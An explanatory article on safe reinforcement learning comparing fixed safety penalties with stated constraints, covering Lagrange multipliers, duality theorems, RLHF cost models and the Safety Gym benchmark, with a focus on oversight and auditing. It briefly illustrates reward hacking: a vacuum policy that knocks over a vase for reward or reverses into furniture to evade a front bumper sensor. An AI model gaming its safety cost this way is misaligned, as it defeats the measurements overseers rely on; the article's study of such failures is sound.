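# Does keeping safety costs separate from task reward help oversight and auditing?

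## Two ways to tell a learning system what is unsafe

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use it for robots, driving software and language models, and they usually want the system to do its task well without causing harm. They can combine both goals in the reward by subtracting points for unsafe behaviour, or they can count unsafe behaviour separately and set a limit on it. The choice affects which numbers are available to people who supervise the system or check it later.

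At each moment, a robot vacuum cleaner is in some state (its position, its battery charge, what its sensors pick up) and chooses an action, such as turning left. The rule it uses to choose is its policy, usually a neural network. Suppose the designer sets a task reward of one point for every square metre of clean floor. Over many runs, training adjusts the network towards policies that collect more points per run. Nobody tells the robot which turns to take, or that there is a vase on the low shelf. If knocking over the vase makes room to clean one more square metre, the policy that does so scores higher.

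So the designer adds a safety cost, a number that counts or grades unsafe behaviour. Here the cost could rise by one for every hard knock against furniture.

### One number, or a number and a limit

The simplest thing to do with the cost is to subtract it:

$$r_{\text{single}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - w\,c(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the task reward and $c$ the safety cost. The designer fixes the penalty weight $w$ before training. With $w = 3$, a run that cleans 40 square metres with two knocks scores 34, the same as a run that cleans 34 square metres with no knocks. Training does not favour either run, and a person who reads only the totals cannot tell them apart.

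Real training environments work this way. In *Ant*, a task in the Farama Foundation's standard Gymnasium library, a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. At each time step, it earns 1 point for staying upright and 1 point for each metre per second of forward speed. It loses 0.5 times the sum of its squared joint commands and 0.0005 times the squared contact forces on its body. If it moves at one metre per second with all eight joints at half power, it earns 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 point per step, minus a small contact penalty. That penalty is the closest term to a safety cost, and the robot can offset it by walking slightly faster.

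The literature often calls such a sum a shaped or scalarized reward. In a narrower technical sense, "reward shaping" means adding hints that speed up learning, such as a small bonus for getting closer to the goal, ideally without changing which policy is best. A safety penalty is not shaping in that sense, because it is meant to change which policy is best.

The alternative has a standard mathematical form, the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. (A plain Markov decision process is the usual model of reinforcement learning: states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.) Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) drew existing work into one theory, and its concerns were those of an engineer: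 delays, losses and throughput. The designer minimizes one cost and puts upper bounds on the others. Routledge, which publishes the book, lists a whole chapter on controlling a queue with a single server. Safe reinforcement learning keeps the bounds and puts a task reward to maximize in place of the first cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m$$

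$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many runs in which the policy $\pi$ chooses the actions, and $t$ is the time step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. There are $m$ safety costs, $c_1$ to $c_m$, and each has its own limit $d_i$. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average task reward among those whose average costs stay within their limits. A weight would set how much extra task reward makes up for a given safety cost, whereas a limit caps the average cost however much reward the policy earns.

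A limit on average cost allows very different behavior in individual runs. A vacuum cleaner limited to an average of two knocks per run can meet the limit by knocking things twice every time, or by hitting nothing in nine runs and twenty things in the tenth. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways to state a safety limit. Limiting the expected total cost is among the most popular, partly because that total has the same mathematical structure as the reward and so fits existing algorithms. Other formulations cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the cost to stay under its limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give robot arms as a case for the per-step version, because exceeding a motor's torque limit even once can ruin the hardware. They also note that the best policy in a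 CMDP sometimes has to randomize between actions to meet its limits exactly. Checking an average limit therefore takes many runs.

How does a training algorithm respect a limit? The common answer is to use a penalty weight that adjusts itself, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. Training starts with some multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each cost, improves the policy for a while, measures the cost, and then updates:

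$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \alpha\,(J_{C_i}(\pi) - d_i)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's limit is two knocks, its multiplier is 1 and the step size is 0.1. If the vacuum cleaner averages five knocks, the multiplier rises to 1.3. If the next policy averages one knock, the multiplier falls to 1.2. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as the "price" of breaking the limit.

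Between updates to the multipliers $\lambda_i$, the policy trains on $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes this as training an ordinary algorithm on "cost-augmented rewards" while the multipliers change in parallel. Until the next update, this is the same as using a single reward, with $\lambda$ in place of $w$. But the next value of $\lambda$ depends only on how the cost compares with its limit, so the method requires a separate measurement of the cost. In theory, with unlimited data, it converges to the best policy within the limits. In practice, Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the process can oscillate. A multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, and one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overly cautious.

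### How language models get their rewards

A language model fits the same scheme. The model is the policy, the user's question is the state and the answer is the action. The difficulty is the score, since no formula measures how good an answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers obtain a score by asking people. Raters see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each answer a score $R$, and in the usual set-up the chance that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

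$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88 per cent chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then begin. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes group relative policy optimization, a popular method available in the open-source training library TRL. The method samples several answers to each question and credits each one for how far its score is above the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores. Many developers also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but TRL leaves this off by default because several recent studies found it unnecessary. When a computer can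 check the answer, simple rules can replace the reward model. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the example of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, which learned from one rule about accuracy and another about format.

Some methods have no reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places RLHF within a wider family of techniques for learning from preferences, including direct methods, which train the language model directly on raters' choices. A developer who uses a direct method has no reward-model score to record for quality or harm.

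If raters are asked only "which answer is better?", each one weighs usefulness against harm privately, and the data contain only the final choice. If they judge helpfulness and harm separately, the developer can train a reward model that scores answers for quality and a separate cost model that scores them for harm.

### Where signals separate and where they merge

A rater who gives a single verdict combines task performance and safety before any number exists. The two signals can also be combined later, and a developer who keeps them separate at one stage often joins them at the next. The four stages are measurement, logging, optimizing and reporting. In measurement, the developer chooses whether to give unsafe behaviour its own number, and in logging, whether to keep that number in the training record. In optimizing, the training algorithm either handles the cost as a separate quantity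 or receives only a total. In reporting, the developer chooses what people outside the project see. A signal that is measured and recorded separately is called a channel, and one system can have several.

For the walking robot, Gymnasium computes each reward term separately and places the terms in a record called "info", but the algorithm trains on their sum. The Farama Foundation's documentation describes the same design for the whole library, where an environment returns one reward and "info" may contain the terms behind it. Language-model tools work similarly. In Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.rl.StepResult*, each step returns one reward number and a set of metrics for the logs, which is empty unless the developer fills it. TRL logs more by default, recording the mean and spread of every reward function under its own name, but it also trains on the weighted sum of the rewards. A developer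 can see one score fall while the total rises, but training still optimizes the total.

Other environments leave it to the user to combine reward and cost. MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes a city-street simulator that returns a cost alongside the reward at each step, a format that the Safety Gym benchmark helped make standard. In Farama Foundation's *mo ant*, a version of the walking robot for algorithms that pursue several objectives, the effort of moving the joints is a separate objective, though one setting adds it to the others. The environment adds the penalty for contact forces to every objective. Readers can therefore learn little about safety from a label such as "multi-objective" unless they know which terms are separate.

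Even methods built for CMDPs eventually merge the reward and cost signals. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses PPO-Lagrangian, which trains separate estimators for future reward and future cost. It combines the two only when it updates the policy, using the multiplier to penalize cost.

Bista argues on principle for separating safety costs from reward when reporting results, because "Reward is the training signal; metrics are how humans judge the system." The book's example is a controller for a communication network. Its reward covers service quality and energy use, while separate costs record each time that delay exceeds 25 milliseconds, packet loss exceeds 1 per cent or the battery falls below 10 per cent. Bista wants published results to list such figures beside the summed reward. The separation in the example is only partial, since energy use is part of the reward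 and delay counts in both the reward and the costs. Bista also warns that developers often rescale rewards to steady the training, and that careless rescaling can distort or hide the safety costs.

Software errors show why the earlier stages matter. Gymnasium's humanoid robot has a penalty for contact forces, but the Farama Foundation says a bug in version 4 meant the penalty was always zero. A total reward still looks plausible when one term is stuck at zero, whereas a separate column of zeros would have stood out. These robots appear in hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands. Separate records can also be wrong, however. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists another fix alongside the repair of the contact penalty. The log entry for joint effort had sometimes contained the contact cost instead.

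### Oversight, auditing and three questions

Oversight means watching and correcting a system during training or use. The people who do it usually work for the developer and can open the logs. Auditing means checking a system, its training record or its developer's claims afterwards, and is usually done by someone who did not train the system. Auditors see only what the developer reports or hands over and what they can measure themselves, so a safety cost recorded only in an internal log can help with oversight without helping an audit.

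Whether separation is worth the trouble in a given case comes down to three questions:

1. Does the separate cost let the people running the system see a violation that the single reward would have hidden?
2. Can an outsider establish whether the system stayed within its limit, without taking the developer's word for it?
3. When breaking the limit would earn more task reward, does training still hold the policy to the limit?

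The answers can differ for the same system. For the walking robot, the first answer is yes, because anyone who opens the side record can see the contact penalty grow. The second is that an outsider can establish little, even with the complete log, because Gymnasium sets no limit on contact to check it against. The third is no, because enough forward speed outweighs any given amount of contact.

A yes to all three questions would still depend on the safety cost measuring the right thing. Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, and a policy can exploit a safety cost in the same way. For example, if the vacuum cleaner's only knock sensor is on its front bumper, a policy can reverse into the furniture without incurring any safety cost.

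## A stated limit compared with a penalty weight

Suppose a company trains a delivery car that can take either of two routes. A trip on the slow route earns a reward of 6 and never ends in a collision. A trip on the fast route earns 10, with a 0.05 chance of a collision.

If the company subtracts a penalty $M$ for each collision, a fast trip is worth $10 - 0.05M$ on average and a slow trip is worth 6. The two are equal at $M = 80$. The best policy always takes the fast route if the penalty is lower than that and always takes the slow route if it is higher.

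If the company instead sets a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip, the best policy mixes the routes. Taking the fast route on a share $p$ of trips causes $0.05p$ collisions per trip, so $p$ can be at most 0.2. The car therefore takes the fast route on one trip in five, for an average reward of $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 6 = 6.8$. The multiplier settles at 80, since at any other value one route would score higher and the policy would always take it.

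Now suppose all pay rises by half, so the rewards become 9 and 15, and the company retrains the car without changing the safety term. A penalty of 100 used to keep the car on the slow route, but it no longer does, because a fast trip now scores 15 − 5 = 10 and a slow one scores 9.

| | Rewards 6 and 10 | Rewards 9 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100: best policy | always slow | always fast |
| Penalty of 100: collisions per 1,000 trips | 0 | 50 |
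| Limit of 0.01: best policy | fast one trip in five | fast one trip in five |
| Limit of 0.01: collisions per 1,000 trips | 10 | 10 |
| Limit of 0.01: multiplier | 80 | 120 |

The limit keeps the number of collisions from depending on the pay, but it is not always safer than the penalty. Before the pay rise, the penalty prevented every collision, while the limit permits some fast driving and therefore ten collisions per 1,000 trips. A company that wants no collisions has to set the limit at zero.

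Under a fixed penalty, a safety improvement can increase collisions. Suppose better brakes cut the collision chance on the fast route to 0.03, and the task reward for a fast trip is the original 10. With a penalty of 100 per collision, a fast trip now scores 10 − 3 = 7, so the retrained car switches to the fast route and collisions rise from 0 to 30 per 1,000 trips. Under the limit, the retrained car takes the fast route on one trip in three, and collisions stay at 10 per 1,000 trips.

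Penalty weights depend on scale in real experiments too. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes an agent that explores an environment with holes. When the researchers lowered the cost of the holes, they needed a larger penalty parameter to get similar behaviour. They advise choosing the parameter to fit the sizes of the reward and the cost.

### The case against fixed weights

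Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien make the fullest argument for limits in *Position* (2025, revised 2026). They argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their argument is about deep learning in general, including reinforcement learning with neural networks.

They start with a problem that no fixed weight can solve. A system has one adjustable number, $x$, between 0 and $\pi/2$. Training should make $\cos x$ as small as possible while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, where $\sin x$ is exactly 0.5 and $\cos x$ is about 0.87. With a penalty weight $c$, training minimizes this sum instead:

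$$\cos x + c \sin x$$

The sum equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$, and its graph bulges upward between them, so the lowest point is always at one end. If $c$ is below 1, training goes to $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, it goes to 0, which is well within the limit but has the worst possible $\cos x$. At $c = 1$ the two ends have equal sums, and the right answer has a higher one.

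A multiplier method found the answer at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tried, but only after they added damping, which makes the multiplier respond to the latest change in the violation as well as to its accumulated total. Without damping, the multiplier either swung back and forth around the solution or got stuck at one end.

They also object to the time developers spend looking for a weight. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and required that at most half of its connections stay active. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5 per cent active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3 per cent. Five more runs, each splitting the remaining range of weights, gave 68.1, 54.2, 39.0, 46.9 and finally 50.5 per cent, which they accepted because it was within one percentage point of the target. The search took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in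 one. However, the run with a weight of 1 already met the limit, and all seven networks classified more than 99.9 per cent of the training data correctly, so the search achieved little beyond getting closer to 50 per cent.

In a more telling experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 points from two classes and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70 per cent. Without the requirement, the average was 50 per cent. They then tested 20 numbers between 0 and 100, using each as a fixed penalty weight and, separately, as the step size for a multiplier.

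No penalty weight hit the target. Weights up to 1 left the average between 50 and 54 per cent. The next weight, 2.15, overshot to 75 per cent and cut accuracy to 74 per cent. Larger weights pushed the average towards 100 per cent, while accuracy fell to about half. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target, each with 84 per cent accuracy. Of the five that failed, one was zero, which cannot change the multiplier, and the other four were too small to reach the target in time.

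Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might find a weight that works between 1 and 2.15, and their multiplier settled between those values, at 1.83. But the experiment shows how narrow the range of workable weights is. A poor weight changes the goal of training, whereas a poor step size only makes training slower or less stable.

Accountability is the part of Ramirez and colleagues' argument that matters most for oversight. If an engineer lowers the delivery car's penalty from 100 to 60 at the original pay, the change looks like ordinary tuning, yet collisions rise from 0 to 50 per 1,000 trips. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.05 has the same effect, but anyone who reads the limit can see that the company has relaxed the requirement. They call a stated level "a claim about the model that is true or false", which people can check, report and contest.

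They offer this as reasoning and do not test it on real auditors or training records. They also assume that someone outside the project can see the limit. An engineer can change a limit in a private settings file as quietly as a penalty weight. A company could also publish a target of 0.01 collisions per trip, train with a penalty, and let outsiders hold it to the target. The accountability comes from stating the level publicly, and constrained training helps because it cannot run until somebody has chosen a level.

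### Five counterarguments

Ramirez and colleagues answer five objections. The one they accept most fully is that a penalty sometimes describes the goal better than a hard limit. When a quantity should only be discouraged and has no meaningful threshold, a hard limit imposes a cutoff that the problem doesn't have. They exclude such cases from their claim.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared a strict constraint with a penalty for controlling the heating and cooling of simulated commercial buildings. One controller was required to keep every zone within its comfort band, and the other received a penalty for each degree outside it. Which did better depended on how the value placed on comfort compared with the shadow price, which is the gain per unit from slightly relaxing the requirement. (For the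 delivery car it is 80, because relaxing the limit by 0.01 collisions raises the average reward by 0.8.) In the buildings, giving up one unit of comfort saved about 0.15 units of energy and carbon. The official score valued a unit of comfort at 0.6, four times as much, and the strict constraint did as well as the best penalty. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with comfort worth much less than 0.15, the penalty did better, by up to 28 per cent.

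Another objection is that a penalty is more convenient, because it gives a single number to optimize with standard tools. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a multiplier works with the same tools and adds only about 5 per cent to training time in the classification test and under 2 per cent for the digit network. That seems to answer the objection when comparing single runs, and the answer is stronger if the penalty method takes seven runs.

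The third objection is that many developers get adequate results from moderate tuning of a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues respond that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting the requirement. This answer is weaker, because a developer who tunes a weight, measures the cost and finds it below the required level has met the requirement. The answer applies only to developers who never check the cost against that level.

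Constrained problems are also difficult to solve. Training estimates the costs from small samples, so the multiplier follows a noisy signal, and the process can oscillate or diverge. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attribute this instability to the ordinary update, which adds up past violations, so the multiplier is still low when a violation begins and still high after it has ended. On one simulated robot task, the cost and the multiplier swung throughout training. Adding terms for the current size of the violation and its trend, as engineers do in many industrial controllers, damped the swings and sharply reduced violations.

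Six years later, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) still describe multipliers that lag behind violations. In *CSPO*, they propose an extra correction that acts only while the policy is over its limit. They also say that fixed penalties need careful tuning to avoid either lasting violations or excessive caution. This fits the reply of Ramirez and colleagues that a penalty moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. A developer can tolerate violations during training in simulation, but perhaps not on a physical robot.

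The last objection is that a system can meet a limit on its training data and break it afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues answer that penalties have the same weakness. That is true, but it still means a stated limit doesn't guarantee how the system will behave after training. Chen and colleagues also trained neural-network controllers for their buildings, including one with a multiplier and a limit of 0.0003 on average comfort loss per step. Late in training, its comfort loss on the training buildings kept falling while its loss on held-out cases rose to between 0.001 and 0.002. Even in training, its loss fell below the limit only in rounds when the building was almost empty. An auditor who assumed from the stated limit that the controller met it would have been wrong.

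### Is a multiplier just another penalty weight?

A more basic objection is that a limit and a penalty are equivalent for the optimizer, so the choice between them is only a matter of presentation. Between updates, a multiplier works exactly like a penalty weight. If the delivery car's multiplier ends at 80, the company could apparently have fixed the penalty at 80 from the start.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved a result that supports much of this objection. The delivery car shows what it means. Charge the car $\lambda$ per collision, but refund $0.01\lambda$ per trip for the collisions that the limit allows. The best average score at that price is

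$$D(\lambda) = \max(6,\; 10 - 0.05\lambda) + 0.01\lambda$$

The penalty for a policy within the limit never exceeds its refund, so the policy's score is at least its task reward. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the reward that any policy can earn within the limit. The bound is 10 at $\lambda = 0$, 8 at 50, 6.8 at 80, and 7 at 100. The lowest bound, 6.8, is exactly what the car earns by driving fast one trip in five, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward achievable within the limit, is zero.

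Paternain and colleagues showed that the gap is zero in every constrained Markov decision process that meets three conditions. The rewards and costs must be bounded, at least one policy must satisfy every limit by some margin, and the policies considered must include every way of randomizing between actions. The key step in the proof is that for any two policies, there is a third whose average reward and costs lie any chosen fraction of the way between theirs. For example, driving fast on one trip in five gives averages between those of always driving slowly and always driving fast. The trade-off curve therefore has no dents containing trade-offs that no weight can reach, so varying the weights and varying the limits produce the same set of best trade-offs.

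The theorem also shows that the cosine example applies only to a system that must settle on one setting, such as the connections of a single network. If the system could choose at random between $x = 0$ and $x = \pi/2$, half the time each, $\sin x$ and $\cos x would both average 0.5, and that average $\cos x$ is better than the 0.87 from the best single value. The example therefore does not refute the equivalence for policies that may randomize and face limits on average cost.

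The conditions matter in practice. With neural networks the gap is only approximately zero, and Paternain and colleagues point out that many policy networks output only an average action and perhaps a spread, so they cannot represent every way of randomizing. The result can also fail when nobody knows exactly how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the limit must hold for a range of transition probabilities. The gap in that example is positive, but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. A company that knew only that its collision chance was between 0.03 and 0.07 would face this kind of problem.

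Even when the gap is zero, the right weight may not lead to the right policy. At a penalty of 80, always driving slowly scores 6, always driving fast scores 10 − 4 = 6, and every mixture of the two also scores 6. Training with that penalty could therefore produce a car that always drives fast and has five times as many collisions as the limit allows, because that car scores as well as one that meets the limit.

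In his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári uses the name "the scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that maximizing a weighted sum of rewards will solve a constrained problem. A problem with a single reward always has a best policy that does not randomize, while a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) may not. So even with the perfect weight, an algorithm that maximizes the weighted sum may return a policy that does not solve the original problem. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, who had proved the zero-gap theorem two years earlier, reached the same conclusion in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in another place between them. Every set of weights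 either makes the agent divide its time wrongly or makes all policies tie.

Szepesvári connects this to the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of one reward signal. He concludes that the hypothesis appears limiting for problems with constraints. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result, that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot express a broader class of problems that includes constrained ones. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues did not expect the hypothesis to be simply true or false, and set out to specify the conditions under which it holds.

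Ties also cause trouble for multiplier methods. When the car's multiplier is slightly below 80, the best policy is always fast, and when it is slightly above, always slow. Training can flip between the two so that collisions average 0.01 per trip over the whole run, although no single policy has that rate. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this in an example where the agent's chance of staying in a region jumped between 0 and 1, while the share of time it spent there averaged exactly one third. They conclude that developers cannot in general stop such a method at an arbitrary point and expect a nearly optimal policy. They propose continuing to update the multiplier after deployment, as a running tally that switches the system's behaviour when it falls behind on a requirement.

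Szepesvári proposes a different remedy, updating the multiplier faster than the policy. He notes that nearly all the papers on learning in constrained problems update the policy faster, which in his small simulation made the policy swing between its extremes indefinitely. He had not seen a complete proof for his version.

An auditor has to test the delivered policy, because a training log with an average of 0.01 collisions per trip does not establish that the car the company put on the road meets the limit. The company may have saved the policy during a phase of training when the car always drove fast.

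The equivalence theorem also concerns the best possible policies, which training may not find. Chen and colleagues compared learned controllers with the same network and the same amount of training. In theory, the fixed comfort weight was high enough for the penalized and constrained problems to have the same solution. But in the longest runs, the controller with a fixed weight had about 13 times the comfort loss of the one with a multiplier, and a higher total loss. They guess that the fixed penalty gave too weak a learning signal because all zones of a building shared one reward, and that the multiplier strengthened the signal by rising from 1 to between 19 and 30 early in training. They did only two long runs per method and did not report trying a fixed weight that high, which might have worked as well.

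### Who sets the number and what record remains

Much of the practical difference between a limit and a penalty weight is in what someone must know to choose the number. A city council or an insurer can demand no more than one collision per hundred trips without knowing anything about pay or routes. To set a penalty of 80, it would need to know both, since $80 = (10 - 6)/0.05$. Realistic problems have no such formula. Paternain and colleagues write that even experts may find choosing the weights as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because a weight has no simple relation to the outcome it produces. So in practice the engineers who run the training choose the penalty weight, while the people who answer for the consequences can set a limit themselves.

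Setting a limit of 0.01 means openly accepting ten collisions per 1,000 trips, and the best policy under that limit chooses at random which customers get the dangerous trip. Szepesvári warns that randomizing raises problems of accountability and explanation in fields such as autonomous driving. Ruling out randomization makes the problem harder to solve, because even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as such problems grow. However, he cites a result from Altman's book that in a finite problem with $n$ limits, some best policy randomizes in at most $n$ states. With a single limit, an auditor of such a policy would have to examine random choices in at most one state.

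A stated limit can also carry over to new conditions better than a penalty weight. In the building study, Chen and colleagues chose the penalty weight that did best on 30 training scenarios, where it scored 0.2 per cent better than the strict constraint. On 48 new buildings, the same weight scored 3.9 per cent worse than the constraint, and 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price differs with the building and the climate. Most of the loss came from a few buildings, and only six did more than 1 per cent worse. A weight about a third as large scored 7.5 per cent worse than the constraint on the training scenarios and 379 per cent worse on the new buildings.

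A weight ten times larger matched the constraint everywhere, which looks like a point in favour of penalties. It worked because the penalty applied only to temperatures outside the comfort band. The delivery company could do the same by charging $K$ for each collision per trip above 0.01 and nothing below that:

$$\text{average reward} - K \max(0,\ \text{collisions per trip} - 0.01)$$

With any $K$ above 80, the best policy is again to drive fast on one trip in five, and with a $K$ of 1,000 that would still be the best policy after the pay rise. But this penalty includes the limit in its formula. Ramirez and colleagues regard such penalties on the excess over the limit as legitimate constrained methods, and instead criticize weights on the cost itself.

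Finally, a multiplier changes during training and leaves a history that supervisors can read, while a fixed weight stays the same throughout. If the delivery car's multiplier rises from 80 to 120 while collisions stay at 0.01 per trip, the incentive to drive fast has grown. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the system cannot meet its limit. The learned building controller showed the same pattern, with its multiplier climbing throughout training to 61 in one run and 50 in the other.

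A developer who uses a fixed weight can still keep most of the record by logging each cost separately. Chen and colleagues could rescore their penalty runs for different values of comfort because they had stored comfort, energy and carbon as separate figures. Some useful measures, however, require a stated limit. Belouadah and colleagues propose reporting how often a policy breaks its limit during training and how quickly it returns to within the limit. If a car is trained with a penalty of 100 and no stated limit, an auditor can count its collisions but can't compute either measure.

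## Safety Gym, the benchmark that made separation a standard

In November 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that return a safety cost separately from the task reward at every step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the tasks, tested five algorithms on them, and proposed constraints as the standard way to study safe exploration. Until then, researchers had used different environments and safety measures, so their methods were hard to compare.

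Safety Gym addressed the problem of safe exploration: a system that learns by trial and error will sometimes try something dangerous. This does no harm in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expected developers to do more training in the real world, because things like human behaviour would be hard to simulate. A robot arm in a factory might move at random early in its training and hit someone.

Ray and colleagues argued that developers should specify safety separately from task performance, and that constraints are a natural way to do so, though they did not favour any particular algorithm. They drew partly on engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. A constraint expresses that requirement directly. They added that most safety requirements have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes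 the system usefully safer. A constraint's limit can be set at that point, whereas a fixed penalty weight keeps rewarding further reductions.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which introduced Safety Gym, raises two objections to penalizing unsafe behavior with a fixed weight. The first, which Ramirez and colleagues later repeated, is that nobody can tell in advance which weight will produce the required level of safety. The second is that a fixed weight does not keep the system safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. A Lagrange multiplier, which adjusts the weight during training, only partly answers the second objection because it rises only after violations have happened.

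OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) argues for constraints using the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a constraint, OpenAI writes, "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs".

### Robots, hazards and a cost for each kind

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in two dimensions, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can do three tasks: reach a series of marked spots (Goal), press whichever button is highlighted (Button), or push a box to a series of spots (Push).

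The robot must avoid five kinds of things. Hazards are circles on the floor that it can drive over but should not enter. Vases are small, fragile objects that it should not touch or move. Pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move quickly. In the Button task, the wrong buttons also count as unsafe.

Each combination of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. Levels 1 and 2 provide 18 environments for testing safety, and level 0 provides nine for checking that an algorithm can learn the task. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a policy cannot memorize a safe path.

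At each step, the environment returns the task reward and puts the costs in the "info" record. The record has a separate entry for each kind of object the robot should avoid, and one for the combined cost. By default, a cost is 1 if the robot did the unsafe thing at that step and 0 otherwise. If Point drives over a hazard while pushing a vase aside in level 2 of Goal, each cost appears under its own name.

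Safety Gym standardized how researchers measure and log costs, but Ray and colleagues left the limit on those costs to the person designing the system. In their own experiments, they allowed an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

This arrangement is useful for outside checks because the environment computes the costs. Anyone with a finished policy can run it in the public simulator and count the unsafe steps without relying on the developer's log. OpenAI hoped that developers would use such measures to test their systems and that governments might use them in safety standards. However, passing in Safety Gym only shows that a robot was safe around simulated objects such as vases.

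Ray and colleagues recommended reporting three measures:

- **Return:** the average task reward per episode.
- **Violation:** how far the average cost per episode exceeds the limit.
- **Cost rate:** the total cost over all of training, divided by the total number of steps.

The cost rate includes harm from earlier in training that the final policy no longer causes. Suppose a robot averages 100 unsafe steps per episode in the first half of training and 10 in the second half. The final policy is well within the limit of 25, but the cost rate is 0.055, more than twice the 0.025 that would result from averaging 25 unsafe steps per episode throughout training.

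Ray and colleagues counted every unsafe step in the cost rate, including those within the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. They acknowledged that the measure cannot distinguish large swings in cost from steady behaviour with the same average, and that a long training run can dilute early harm. They ranked any finished agent that broke the limit below every agent that met it, regardless of reward.

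### How CPO failed

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. Two were standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), trained on the task reward alone. Two more were versions of PPO and TRPO with a multiplier. The fifth was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates its penalty coefficient from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the old one.

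They scaled the results so that plain PPO scores 1.0 on each measure. A violation of 0.5, for example, means exceeding the limit by half as much as PPO did. These are the averages over all 18 environments, from the largest violation to the smallest:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
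| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

On return alone, CPO looks far better than the other two constrained methods. But its excess over the limit was more than half that of an algorithm that ignored safety. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO's updates. The result contradicted the original 2017 CPO paper, whose lead author, Joshua Achiam, was one of the three people who created Safety Gym.

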